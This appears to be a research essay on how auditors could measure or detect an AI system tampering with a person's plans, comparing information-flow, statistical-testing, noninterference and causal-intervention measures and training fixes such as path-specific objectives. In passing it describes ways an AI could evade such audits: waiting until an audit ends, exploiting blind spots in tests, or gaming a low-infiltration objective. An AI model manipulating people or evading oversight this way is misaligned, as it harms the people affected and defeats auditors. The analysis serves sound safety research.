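The reversing AI is a version of an example in *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015). Ada's next plan is V XOR E, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. The conditional measure gives 1 bit and the unconditional measure gives 0, as with two coins and a record of whether they match.

The same is true with the roles exchanged. Ada's old plan reveals nothing about the new one to someone who hasn't seen the coin, and 1 bit to someone who has. But the new plan has only 1 bit of uncertainty, so the coin and the old plan can't each have supplied a separate bit. James and colleagues conclude that the bit comes from both together, and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to one of them. The unconditional value of zero is no better, since it misses an obvious influence.

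They trace the error to a habit of treating conditioning as subtraction, as if I(X; Y | Z) were what X and Y share once Z's influence is gone. They explain the difference with the "partial information decomposition", which divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts: what only one source reveals, what only the other reveals, what either would reveal alone (redundant information, R) and what they reveal only in combination (synergistic information, S). If U is the part that only the AI's coin reveals, then

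- the unconditional measure is U + R;
- the conditional measure is U + S.

So conditioning removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. James and colleagues think it natural to count only U as information flow, but there was no generally accepted way to calculate U.

For a safety rule, though, including S seems right. An AI that reverses Ada's plans at random interferes with her as much as one that replaces them, and her old plan's contribution to the result doesn't excuse the interference. Clarkson and Schneider also get 1 bit for a program that XORs a trusted and an untrusted input, and they consider this correct. A later variant, which *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) calls intrinsic transfer entropy, leaves synergy out. It would give 0 for the reversing AI, so it may be suitable for tracing where information came from, but not for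 protecting Ada.

The loss of R is more worrying. If the AI shows Ada the coin while overwriting her plan with it, her perception already predicts the new plan, so E adds no information. Infiltration is then 0, even though she has no say in what she plans. A developer who trained an AI system to keep infiltration low might get one that reveals its tampering instead of one that stops tampering.

### Tampering that never varies

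An AI that always sets Ada's plan to "accept" also has an infiltration of 0, because neither the AI's bit nor her next plan is uncertain. Something similar happened harmlessly in Schreiber's simulations, where the units settled into a fixed state at some coupling strengths and transfer entropy correctly fell to zero because no information was moving between them. No information is moving into Ada either, but she has lost control of her plan.

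Exfiltration is also 0, since scanning a plan that is always "accept" provides no information. According to Critch, an information boundary is perfect when both quantities are zero. By that standard, Ada's boundary is perfect once the AI has permanently fixed her plan.

Something similar happens if the AI flips its coin once and enforces the result from then on. The first step counts for 1 bit. After that, Ada's present plan already equals the AI's bit, so every later step counts for 0 and the average shrinks the longer the AI keeps control.

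Whether tampering counts as constant also depends on what the auditor knows. Suppose an auditor knows that the AI permanently imposes one of two plans, but not which one, and considers both equally likely. The AI's bit then varies across the histories the auditor considers possible, so the auditor calculates 1 bit for the first step. A second auditor, who has read the AI's code and knows that the plan is "accept", calculates 0. The measured violation can therefore fall to zero just because an auditor understands the AI better. This is a problem for Critch's hope that observers who disagree about values could still agree on the number of bits.

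Clarkson and Schneider also define *suppression*, the amount of information about the correct output that is missing from the actual output. If Ada's own rule would have produced either plan with equal probability, a plan that is always "accept" has lost 1 bit, so measuring suppression reveals the case that infiltration misses. But this requires knowing what her rule would have produced, and it doesn't detect every change to her plans. They treat a program that XORs the correct output with a known constant as acceptable, because any user who knows the constant can recover the original. An AI that reversed every one of Ada's plans would therefore have zero suppression. It would also have zero infiltration, since it always does the same thing. To detect it, someone would have to switch the reversal off and see what changes.

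### Plans with more than one bit

Most of what goes on in a person takes more than one bit to describe, and for continuous quantities the number of bits counted can be infinite. Suppose Ada's plan is the lowest price she will accept, which can be any real number, and the AI adds a random amount of up to a millionth of a penny. If nothing else changes the price, someone who knows the old price can subtract it from the new one to find exactly how much the AI added. That amount has infinitely many decimal places, so infiltration is infinite.

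Bian and Bollt (2025) prove a general version in *The problem of infinite information flow*. If a system's next state is exactly determined by its own present state and the source's, then under mild continuity assumptions the transfer entropy is either zero or infinite, so it can show whether information flows but not how much.

Randomness inside Ada makes infiltration finite. If her price also drifts by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one pound per step, and the AI's nudges are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one penny, infiltration is ½ log₂(1 + 0.01²), or about 0.00007 bits. That seems sensible, but Bian and Bollt warn against adding noise to a model just to get finite answers. They study rules that multiply a number between 0 and 1 by a whole number d and keep the fractional part, so a larger d scrambles the input more. With uniform noise of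 width ε, the mutual information between input and output is ln(1/ε) for every d, so it depends only on the noise and doesn't measure how much the rule scrambles the input.

They recommend rounding instead. If both numbers are rounded to a grid of width Δ, the mutual information for an evenly distributed input is

ln(1/Δ) − ln d,

in natural units instead of bits. This puts the rules in the right order, with less information getting through as d grows. (The formula for more general rules is still a conjecture.) The number itself still depends on the grid, and a grid ten times finer adds 3.3 bits. Anyone who reports a person's infiltration in bits would therefore have to state the resolution too.

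### Bits and harm

Even a perfect count of bits would not measure harm. Suppose the AI flips a coin and poisons Ada if it lands heads. Everything inside her depends on the result, but infiltration is at most 1 bit, because a coin flip carries no more than that. Infiltration is 0 if the AI is certain to poison her, and 0.011 bits if it poisons her with a probability of one in a thousand and nothing else could have killed her. That second figure is less than a quarter of the 0.052 bits for an AI that occasionally changes her mind about an offer.

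An hour's lecture, by contrast, carries thousands of bits. It reaches Ada through her ears, so it adds nothing to infiltration, but a device that wrote the same lecture straight into her memory would add nearly all of it, even though she might be grateful. A common cold virus has a genome of about 7,000 letters, each worth up to two bits, so a cold could count for thousands of times as much as a murder.

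Clarkson and Schneider state that contamination measures only how much untrusted information is in the output, not what the user does with it. An output still counts as contaminated even if the user filters out all the untrusted information. This is reasonable for a program, because its designers can decide that certain outputs must contain nothing untrusted. Applying the measure to people also requires someone to judge which bits matter.

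### Whether reading a mind violates it

Lakin's definition of a violation mentions only infiltration, but he doesn't regard exfiltration as harmless. In a footnote he relates it to privacy and the absence of mind-reading, and he writes that people want to affect the world through their actions, not by having their minds read. Computer security treats the two directions as a pair. Clarkson and Schneider derive their formula for contamination from an existing formula for the leakage of secrets by replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted". An engineer would normally want to limit both contamination and leakage.

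Leaks can do damage. If the AI works for whoever made Ada the offer and learns that she plans to accept, it can advise its employer not to improve the terms. Ada is then worse off, even though nothing has entered her except through her senses.

Still, exfiltration seems a poor definition of a privacy violation, because E′ includes everything outside Ada. Lakin mentions that brain waves spread into the fields around a person, and these count as exfiltration whether or not anything records them. A better candidate would replace (P′, E′) with the AI's own memory, so that only what the AI had learned would count. Even then, a doctor's scan would count the same as a spy's unless the definition also included consent.

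Prediction is a harder problem. Suppose the AI already knows from Ada's past purchases that she is 90% likely to refuse. The scan that leaked 0.53 bits about an unpredictable plan now leaks only 0.21, because the AI has less to learn. If the AI can predict her perfectly, the scan leaks nothing and the AI doesn't need it, because all the information left through her actions, which is the permitted route. But Lakin observes that someone who believed they were about to become this predictable, and didn't want to be, would probably take evasive action. Such a person is trying to keep their plans secret, and exfiltration measures only one of the ways they can lose that secrecy.

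## Estimating the flow from limited data

All of Ada's figures so far come from a model whose probabilities we chose. For a real person, an auditor would have to estimate the figures from a record, which might contain her messages, some readings from a watch and her own reports of what she plans to do. Critch's formulas in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* require the complete state of the world and the probabilities of all its possible histories, but the auditor could observe only one of those histories.

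### How long to watch Ada

In the best case, the auditor can read Ada's plan and the AI's coin at each step, and he knows the rule f by which she forms her plans. At q = 0.01, he can still see an overwrite in only about 1 step in 200, because half of all overwrites match the plan she would have formed herself. The probability of seeing none in N steps is 0.995^N, which is 37% after 200 steps and about 5% after 600. If Ada makes one plan a day, 600 steps take about 20 months.

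If the auditor sees no overwrite in 600 steps, they can say with 95% confidence that q is no more than about 0.01, so infiltration is no more than about 0.005 bits. After 6,000 steps without a visible overwrite, the limit on q would be 0.001. The limit never reaches zero, and it is valid only if the AI behaves the same way throughout, so an AI that waits until the audit is over to start overwriting would pass.

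People also change their minds for reasons that aren't recorded. Suppose Ada departs from her own rule at 2% of the steps where the AI leaves her alone, and the auditor doesn't know this rate. A departure then no longer proves an overwrite, so he has to check whether departures are more common when the coin disagrees with her rule (2.98%) than when it agrees (1.98%). To detect that difference 95% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, he needs about 10,500 steps, or nearly 29 years of daily plans.

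This is still the easy case, because every variable is a single bit. In *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013) derive intervals that require no assumptions about the probabilities, as long as each variable has finitely many possible values. To estimate infiltration, the auditor can sort the steps into eight groups by Ada's present plan, action and perception, then look within each group for a connection between the coin and her next plan. With 20 bits to sort by, there are about a million groups, and a group with only one step can't be used to tell whether the coin and her next plan vary together.

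### Continuous variables

If Ada's perception is a continuous quantity, such as the loudness of a voice, no two steps ever match exactly. Infiltration is zero exactly when her next plan and action are independent of the environment, given her present state and perception, so an auditor can check for infiltration by testing for conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018) prove a limit on such tests in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm for every possible distribution without infiltration, then its chance of detecting infiltration is also at most 5%, however large the infiltration is, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting infiltration at random 5% of the time.

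The proof starts with any case of real infiltration and copies Ada's next plan into the far decimal places of the loudness she hears. This change can be made too small for any given instrument to detect, but someone who knew the exact loudness could now read off her plan. The environment then adds no further information about the plan, so infiltration is zero. Since the auditor's data look the same in both cases, a test that reported infiltration in the first would also report it in the second.

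*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses the thirtieth decimal place. Suppose that digit of the loudness Ada hears affects both her plan and the AI's state. If we measure loudness to only three places, her plan and the AI's state will seem strongly related, even though all the influence on her came through her ears. Rounding the loudness makes a test possible, but we are then testing whether her plan and the AI's state are independent given the rounded loudness instead of the exact loudness.

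Hidden digits can also conceal infiltration. Suppose the AI sets Ada's plan to match its own coin flip when the thirtieth digit is even, and to the opposite when it is odd. Infiltration is then a full bit, but her plan looks independent of the coin to anyone who can't see that digit.

Shah and Peters conclude that a tester needs knowledge of the subject. Here, nobody can hear a difference in the thirtieth decimal place of loudness, so the auditor could reasonably assume that tiny changes in loudness make little difference to what Ada plans. Valid and useful tests exist under suitable smoothness assumptions of this kind. But an AI developer accused of tampering could dispute the assumption, and the auditor could not settle that dispute from the data alone.

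Most practical tests have only a weaker guarantee: for each distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to the chosen level, but no sample size is given that works for all distributions. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that for any such test, there is some dependence that it will detect hardly more often than its false-alarm rate, even as the amount of data grows without limit. Whether such a test could eventually detect every form of dependence had been an open question, and two published claims that it could rested on faulty proofs.

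Sutherland also has a positive result, which seems more useful for safety. For any level of dependence the auditor considers important, there is a test that detects anything above that level with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. Below that level, the test still does better than chance. If the false-alarm rate is 5% and the dependence is half the chosen level, the alarm goes off about 52% of the time in the long run. Sutherland measures dependence by differences between probabilities, so the auditor can't directly use a limit in bits. He also can't know whether his record is long enough.

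### Tests that people use

Shah and Peters propose a test, the generalised covariance measure, that turns the problem into one of prediction. The auditor predicts Ada's next plan from her present state and perception, predicts the AI's state from the same variables, and checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. The main requirement for a correct false-alarm rate is that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of steps. The predictions can meet this requirement even if they improve fairly slowly as n grows.

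The test can miss infiltration when correlations cancel. In the earlier example, the AI reverses Ada's plan when its coin lands heads, and infiltration is 1 bit. Heads makes her accept if she planned to refuse, and refuse if she planned to accept. When she is equally likely to hold either plan, the two correlations cancel and the average is zero. A weighted version of the test, which He and colleagues also discuss, could detect this AI by counting the two cases with opposite signs, but someone would have to think of the right weights.

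He et al. doubt that hidden digits explain why tests so often fail in practice. They studied a more flexible test based on kernels, functions that score how similar two data points are, and traced its false alarms to errors in the predictions. Suppose the auditor's model leaves out the tone of a message, which affects Ada and also reflects the AI's state. Tone then contributes to both sets of errors, so they are correlated even without infiltration. Choosing a better kernel for the conditioning variables made the test more sensitive but also tended to produce more false alarms.

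### Proving that a flow is large

An auditor who has found some infiltration may want to prove that there is a lot of it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N independent samples and returns a number of bits, with 99% confidence that the true mutual information is at least that large. If the method has to work for every distribution, then at least 96% of the time its answer will be no more than

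2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits,

for N of 50 or more. (They state the limit in natural units, as 2 ln N + 5.) The same limit applies to infiltration, because it too can't exceed the entropy of Ada's next state, and the proof is about entropy.

The argument resembles the birthday problem. Suppose the auditor records 600 of Ada's memories and no two are the same. The number of possible memories must be fairly large, or he would have seen a repeat. But a few million equally likely memories would produce 600 different ones nearly every time, and so would any larger number, so he can't distinguish a few million possibilities from infinitely many. A few million possibilities amount to only about 22 bits.

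With 600 samples the limit is about 26 bits, and with a million it is 47. The auditor would need about 10^149 samples to prove that a device had written 1,000 bits of a lecture into Ada's memory. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large flows as the difference between two entropies. This gives sensible results in their experiments, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

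For a safety rule, this limit seems much less serious than the one on conditional independence. If the rule allows Ada half a bit of infiltration, the auditor only needs to prove that the flow exceeds half a bit, not that it reaches a thousand bits. The limit matters more for anyone who wants to rank violations by size.

### Causes that the auditor didn't record

More data won't correct for a missing variable. Suppose a radio bulletin reports each morning whether prices have risen. Ada hears it, and her next plan follows it 90% of the time. The AI system also receives it, and its state follows it 90% of the time. The AI does nothing to Ada, and the bulletin reaches her through her ears, so infiltration is zero.

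An auditor who records her messages but not the radio will find that her plan and the AI's state match 82% of the time. If the bulletins are as unpredictable as coin flips, he will calculate an infiltration of 1 − h(0.18) = 0.32 bits, about the same as if the AI overwrote her plan at half of all steps. A longer record would make his estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

A different mistake is possible when the hidden cause does bypass perception. Suppose a stuffy room dulls Ada's thinking and also overheats the computer that runs the AI. The infiltration is real, but it comes from the air. An auditor who puts the AI's state in the formula in place of the whole environment, as anyone would in practice, will wrongly attribute the infiltration to the AI.

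Computer security has the same difficulty. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argues that one well-known theory of information flow is really a theory of information sharing, and calls the proper treatment of causal factors "very tricky".

### Working from the design

Engineers who want to keep secrets inside a computer don't have to rely on samples, because they can read the program. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, treat a system as a machine with a known set of states, users and commands, and a rule for what each command does. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To check this, take any sequence of commands w, delete those of the first group, G, and compare the outputs that a user u in the second group receives:

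output to u after w = output to u after (w without G's commands).

The equation has to hold for every possible sequence. A shared printer that displays "busy" violates it, because deleting one user's print job changes what the next user sees.

This condition is known as *noninterference*. Unlike with infiltration, an engineer can prove it for sequences that have never occurred, and so certify that interference is exactly zero. Infiltration also misses tampering that never varies, but noninterference catches it because deleting the AI's commands would still change the output. The definition can be limited to particular commands, so a policy could allow the AI to send messages and forbid everything else.

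The proof applies only to what the model contains. Goguen and Meseguer mention that users can presumably also get information outside the system, but don't try to describe how. The exact condition proved also matters. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared formally verified systems and found that they used different versions of noninterference, which makes it harder to say what each proof guarantees.

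Strict noninterference is often too strong a requirement. A login screen's response has to depend on the password, so a rejected guess reveals a little about it. With a million equally likely passwords, one guess reveals about 0.00002 bits on average. *Quantitative information flow* is the study of how to measure such leaks so that engineers can permit small ones. Clarkson and Schneider point out that analyzing a program's code might give an upper limit on average contamination, their equivalent of infiltration.

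One of their examples is a program that outputs only those bits of an untrusted number that a trusted mask selects. If the mask selects one bit, at most one bit can get through, which is clear without running the program. If the program then runs again on the same number, with a mask that selects the old bit and a new one, adding the two runs gives 3 bits. The total contamination is only 2 bits, because the user already knew one of them. Adding up infiltration step by step could overcount in the same way. *Automatically calculating quantitative integrity measures for imperative programs* (Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, 2015) describes a tool that calculates contamination from the program itself, though only for a small programming language.

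### Why a log of actions is not enough

Modern AI agents are harder to analyse than such programs, so the companies that run them often keep logs instead. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a plain log of actions can't show whether information flowed. In his example, one AI agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends a message to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted. There is a violation only if something from the documents ended up in the message. The log contains one read and one send either way, so even an unaltered log can't show whether a violation occurred.

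Janssen argues that the record needs labels for which source is confidential and which recipient must not have the information. It also needs *provenance*, a trail of what each piece of data came from. Even then, the record of a single run doesn't include what the desk would have received if the first agent had read nothing, so a full check of noninterference needs some knowledge of how the system works. Janssen designed an experiment to test this argument with panels of experts but hasn't yet reported results.

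Provenance also has gaps. Janssen lists the internal state of an AI model, summaries that lose track of their sources, and people who read something on one screen and type it into another. The last gap is a serious problem for measuring infiltration, because the trail breaks whenever information passes through a person, so it can't show what happened inside that person.

Clarkson and Schneider note that their theory doesn't strictly need a program, only inputs, outputs and a way to calculate the probabilities of the outputs from those of the inputs. Ada has inputs and outputs, but nobody has her source code or a complete list of her inputs. For a person, that list would have to include drugs, heat and anything else that acts on the brain.

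Engineers could still bound the flow from the AI's side by limiting its connection to the world. If that connection is a single cable that carries 1,000 bits per step, the system can't send Ada more than that by any route. But a page of plain text is about 24,000 bits, so a useful assistant needs a much higher limit, and the limit doesn't distinguish between what she reads and what bypasses her senses.

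## Intervening to find what the AI causes inside the region

The online writer Dalcy argues that whether Critch's formulas find a boundary depends on the probability distribution over histories that someone puts into them.

Dalcy's example is a glider in Lenia, a simulated world of soft-edged moving patterns, some of which hold together like living things. A robust glider seems to have a boundary because it stays intact when things hit it. But suppose we consider only histories in which one glider crosses an otherwise empty world in a random direction. The front half is then enough to predict where that half will be next, so the back half adds no information and infiltration into the front half is 0. The same is true of almost any other piece of the glider, so almost any piece seems to have a boundary. Including histories with bullets and other patterns removes these accidental boundaries,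 but someone then has to judge which hazards to include and how likely each one is.

Dalcy concedes that Critch's definition is already causal in a trivial sense. A distribution over complete histories covers everything that might happen to the glider, so it contains natural experiments. Comparing histories in which bullets hit the glider with histories in which they don't shows what bullets do. But this works only if the distribution includes both kinds of history, and there may be no canonical distribution to use.

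Dalcy would start instead from the stable mechanisms of the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a limited supply of food. These mechanisms determine which histories can happen and help in choosing which interventions to try, as in the experiments Kenton and colleagues use to find agents. Someone still has to decide that the gun belongs in the model, but people can probably agree on mechanisms more easily than on frequencies. For example, two auditors who disagree about how often an AI will use a device that overwrites Ada's plans can still agree on what the device does.

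### Setting the AI's bit by hand

The simplest measure of this kind is the average causal effect, which Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, describe before proposing their own. For Ada it is

P(V′ = 1 | do(E = 1)) − P(V′ = 1 | do(E = 0)).

Let p be the probability that her own rule would produce "accept". If the auditor sets the AI's bit to 1, she plans to accept with probability q + (1 − q)p. If he sets it to 0, the probability is (1 − q)p. The difference is q, regardless of p or how often the AI's bit would otherwise have been 1.

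Unlike infiltration, this measure detects an AI that always imposes "accept", even if the auditor has read its code. The effect is then 1, because setting the bit to 0 would have made Ada refuse. The measure also includes overwrites that happen to match her own plan.

Janzing and colleagues reject the average causal effect because it can miss an influence that depends on another variable. For example, it misses the AI that reverses Ada's plan when its coin lands heads, unless the auditor also sets her present plan.

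The usual version of the measure compares averages for a quantity such as Ada's lowest acceptable price, so it would show no effect if an AI made her price swing wildly around the same average.

An auditor could also start with the AI's actions. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) defines an agent's "sphere of influence" as the observed variables whose probabilities later change when the agent sets one of its own actions. The purpose is to help a learning system ignore what it can't affect, but a developer could use the same test to check whether an AI can affect Ada's plan. The test could miss the AI that reverses her plan, because it compares overall probabilities, and a reversal can leave those unchanged. It could also flag an AI that only talks to Ada, since talking changes her plans too.

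### Counting bits under intervention

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, combine interventions with information theory. They begin with an analogy to hydrologists, who trace a river by adding a dye that isn't normally in the water and looking for it downstream. Similarly, one could inject noise into a system and see where it turns up. Ay and Polani warn that the analogy is imperfect because flows of information, unlike flows of water, aren't additive.

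Their *information flow* is the number of bits that a result reveals about its source when the source's value comes from an intervention. In the simplest case,

I(E → V′) = Σ p(e) p(v′ | do(e)) log₂ [p(v′ | do(e)) / Σ p(e*) p(v′ | do(e*))],

where e* runs over all values of the AI's bit. They also define a version that holds other variables fixed, again by intervention.

One of their examples shows why recordings can't replace interventions. In Ada's terms, suppose her plan and the AI's bit start out different and swap at every step. A recording would show each alternating between 0 and 1, just as it would if Ada and the AI each reversed their own bit and had no contact. Transfer entropy is 0 in both cases because Ada's past is enough to predict her next plan. The information flow from the AI to Ada is 1 bit if they swap and 0 if they don't.

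Dalcy suspected that informational and causal separation need different measures. *Directed Information* (2026) partly connects the two. If nothing else acts on both Ada and the AI, the average gap in bits between observing the AI's whole record and setting it equals the information that flows back from her to the AI. Suppose the AI only keeps a diary of her plans. The diary predicts her record very well, but all the information they share is feedback from her, and changing the diary wouldn't change her. This connection doesn't help with swapping. Directed information from the AI to Ada is 0 there too, as Janzing and colleagues point out, because it also conditions on her past.

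Janzing and colleagues also object to Ay and Polani's measure. Suppose the AI reads Ada's messages and replaces each of her plans with whatever the latest message recommends. If the auditor holds the message fixed, the AI's bit is fixed too, so no information can flow from it, even though the AI dictates every plan. The result would differ if the AI chose its bit first and the message copied it. Janzing and colleagues think the strength of an influence on Ada should not depend on how the influences on her came to be correlated.

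They propose treating the arrow from the AI to Ada's plan as a wire and cutting it. The loose end then receives random values, drawn with the same frequencies as the AI's actual bits but independent of everything else. *Causal strength* is the distance in bits between the probabilities before and after the cut:

C(E → V′) = Σ P(e, z, v′) log₂ [P(v′ | e, z) / Σ P(e*) P(v′ | e*, z)],

where z stands for the other direct causes of Ada's plan. They compare the cut to redistributing a vaccine at random. The same number of people get vaccinated, but who gets the vaccine no longer depends on age or on who asked for it.

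Causal strength is never less than the conditional mutual information given the other direct causes, and the two are equal when the AI's bit is independent of those causes. In Ada's original model the bit is independent, so causal strength equals infiltration. The measures differ in some of these cases, where the AI controls her plan completely (all figures are in bits):

| What the AI does at every step | Infiltration | Information flow, other causes held fixed | Causal strength | Auditor sets the AI's bit by a fair coin |
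|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces her plan with a coin flip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses her plan if the coin lands heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaces her plan with a coin flip and shows her the coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaces her plan with what her message recommends | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always replaces her plan with "accept" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is a modified version of Ay and Polani's measure that uses evenly spread interventions instead of the AI's usual behaviour. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) uses this type of score to measure the influence between an agent and its environment. The experimenter makes one of two interventions at random and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of results. In its standard form, this divergence is the number of bits of information a result gives about which of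 two equally likely interventions came before it.

### Actual and possible influence

The two measures give 0 for an AI that always imposes "accept" because both weight each value of its bit by how often the bit takes that value. Janzing and colleagues chose this weighting deliberately, to measure factual influence rather than potential influence. They identify potential influence with *channel capacity*, the most information that any choice of inputs could send through the connection. They prefer factual influence because it reflects changes that often happen, whereas the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data.

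This preference is hard to accept when the aim is to protect Ada. If the AI dictates every plan but chooses "accept" only 1% of the time, causal strength is only 0.08 bits, even though she never makes a plan of her own. If the AI chose by flipping a fair coin, causal strength would be 1 bit.

Evenly spread interventions have the opposite problem, because they count influence that the AI has never used. Suppose Ada has an implant that could impose either plan but has never been switched on. An auditor who tries both commands equally often will measure 1 bit, just as he would for an AI that has controlled her for years. He could distinguish the two cases by comparing what the implant actually does with what happens when it is off, but he would first have to decide what "off" means. A rule against having the power to tamper would need the potential measure, but a rule against using that power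 needs a different one, and causal strength doesn't quite fit.

An auditor who intervenes therefore doesn't need to assign arbitrary probabilities to different histories, but must still make an arbitrary choice of which settings to try and how much weight to give each. The average causal effect seems to avoid this choice only because the AI's state is a single bit. If the AI could impose a hundred different plans, the auditor would have to pick two of them to compare.

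Scoring AI systems separately can also miss an effect they have together. Janzing and colleagues point out that a set of arrows can have some strength even if each arrow alone has none. Suppose three AI assistants receive the same coin flip and impose on Ada whatever plan most of them choose. Cutting off any one of them changes nothing, because the other two still agree, so each has a causal strength of 0. Cutting off all three at once gives a strength of 1 bit.

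Causal strength also doesn't measure how much each cause contributes, and *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that Janzing and colleagues never intended it to. Ay and Polani's flow is awkward to divide between two sources because their combined flow need not equal the flow from one plus what the other adds. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) derives a measure that does add up this way and also has the properties that Janzing and colleagues want.

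### Separating tampering from persuasion

Setting the AI's bit to 1 would affect Ada's plan even if the AI only told her something. To find a crossing, the auditor has to separate the direct effect on her interior from the effect that goes through her perception. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines both kinds of effect. One of its examples comes from discrimination cases, where a US court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and nothing else had changed. Any difference in the employer's action would be a direct effect of race.

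In Ada's case, suppose she normally accepts offers with probability 0.2. The AI replaces her usual message with a more persuasive one, which would raise this to 0.6. It also overwrites her plan with "accept" with probability 0.25, so she accepts with probability

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.70.

| Ada's chance of accepting | Without overwriting | With overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Old message | 0.20 | 0.40 |
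| New message | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The direct effect is 0.10 with the new message and 0.20 with the old one. Overwriting can make a difference only when Ada would have refused, which is less common with the new message. Comparing an imposed plan of "accept" with an imposed plan of "refuse" would give 0.25 with either message, but only because the overwriting in this model does not depend on what she has read.

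Pearl calls the direct effect *controlled* if the investigator chooses the message, and *natural* if the message is the one Ada would have received had the AI done nothing. The AI's natural direct effect on her is therefore 0.20. Its natural indirect effect, through the message alone, is 0.40. These sum to 0.60, but the AI raised her chance of accepting by only 0.50. Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect unless the system is linear. Averaging over both orders of switching on the two paths, as the Shapley value does, is another convention, and it gives 0.15 for the direct effect and 0.35 for the effect through the message.

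The choice of reference message can even completely hide tampering. Suppose the AI gives Ada a message telling her to accept and a drug that makes her believe whatever she reads. Neither changes her plan on its own, but together they make her accept, so the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0 because the drug doesn't change her plan if she reads the old message. The natural indirect effect is also 0 because the new message doesn't change her plan without the drug.

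Pearl gives a medical version, in which a treatment works only with aspirin and the patient takes aspirin only when treated. The treatment has no natural direct effect on this patient, but it has a controlled direct effect, which Pearl defines as making a difference for at least one setting of the other variables. This seems the better test for whether a crossing has occurred, since it would detect the drug. However, it doesn't give the crossing a single size, and an auditor can't try every message Ada might read.

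### Removing the reason to tamper

A developer might instead train an AI system so that it gains nothing by tampering. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this for what it calls "delicate" parts of the world. A variable is delicate if it is hard to say which values are desirable and if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example, and Ada's plans probably qualify.

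They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs that mark the AI's decisions and rewards. An AI has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if also being able to set that variable independently could earn it a different reward than its best policy does. A diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the AI's decision, through the variable, to its reward. If the AI earns one point whenever Ada accepts, a chain runs from its decision through her plan to its points.

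A *path-specific objective* breaks the chain during training. The developer calculates the AI's reward as if some of its effects had not happened, using the values that the delicate variables would have had under a default action. The result depends on which arrows the developer cuts:

- With no arrows cut, the AI expects 0.70 points if it sends the new message and overwrites Ada's plan.
- If only the direct arrow to her plan is cut, it expects 0.60 points whether or not it overwrites. It still benefits from persuading her.
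- If every route to her plan is cut, it expects 0.20 points whatever it does, so it has no reason to tell her anything.

Farquhar and colleagues cut every route to the delicate variable. Someone who wants to forbid crossings but allow conversation would cut only the direct arrow.

Their first experiment is a small game in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which is worth 10 points, while the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective values its actions as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. In another version, the agent acts at random 10% of the time and sometimes pushes the person in by accident, after which it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this useful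 adaptation. But an agent that calculates its reward as if nobody were in the river also has no reason to be careful near the river.

The second experiment simulated a recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and the usual training rewarded the system when they clicked. Removing the system's incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without much loss of accuracy. But the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A system that predicts people's tastes well shows them the same topics more often, which strengthens those tastes whether or not the system has an incentive to change them.

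The missing condition is *stability*, Farquhar and colleagues' term for when undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. This argument is weakest for crossings, because Ada gets no chance to question a plan that the AI has written into her head, as she could with a message.

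*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) already had separate terms for the two problems. A control incentive concerns the variables that an AI's policy aims to manipulate, while an impact incentive concerns the variables it will affect, intentionally or not. A policy can affect a variable without aiming to manipulate it when a harmful effect happens to accompany a profitable one. Farquhar and colleagues, drawing on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), imagine that the articles a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A system optimising only for the user's interest would then radicalise them systematically, without using the change in their beliefs as a means to anything.

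*MONA* (2025) presents a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, but not for its later effects. The paper uses these diagrams to prove that an AI trained this way has no control incentive over later states, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates one over every future state. So the AI would have no reason to overwrite Ada's plan today to make a sale next week. It could still have a reason if the sale happened at once or if tampering won the overseer's approval.

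*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses causal influence diagrams to guide agents built on language models. In one diagram, an agent receives code and decides whether to run it, and the decision affects helpfulness and safety. A diagram in a prompt may improve the agent's choices, but it doesn't change the objective from the agent's training, so the proofs about incentives don't apply.

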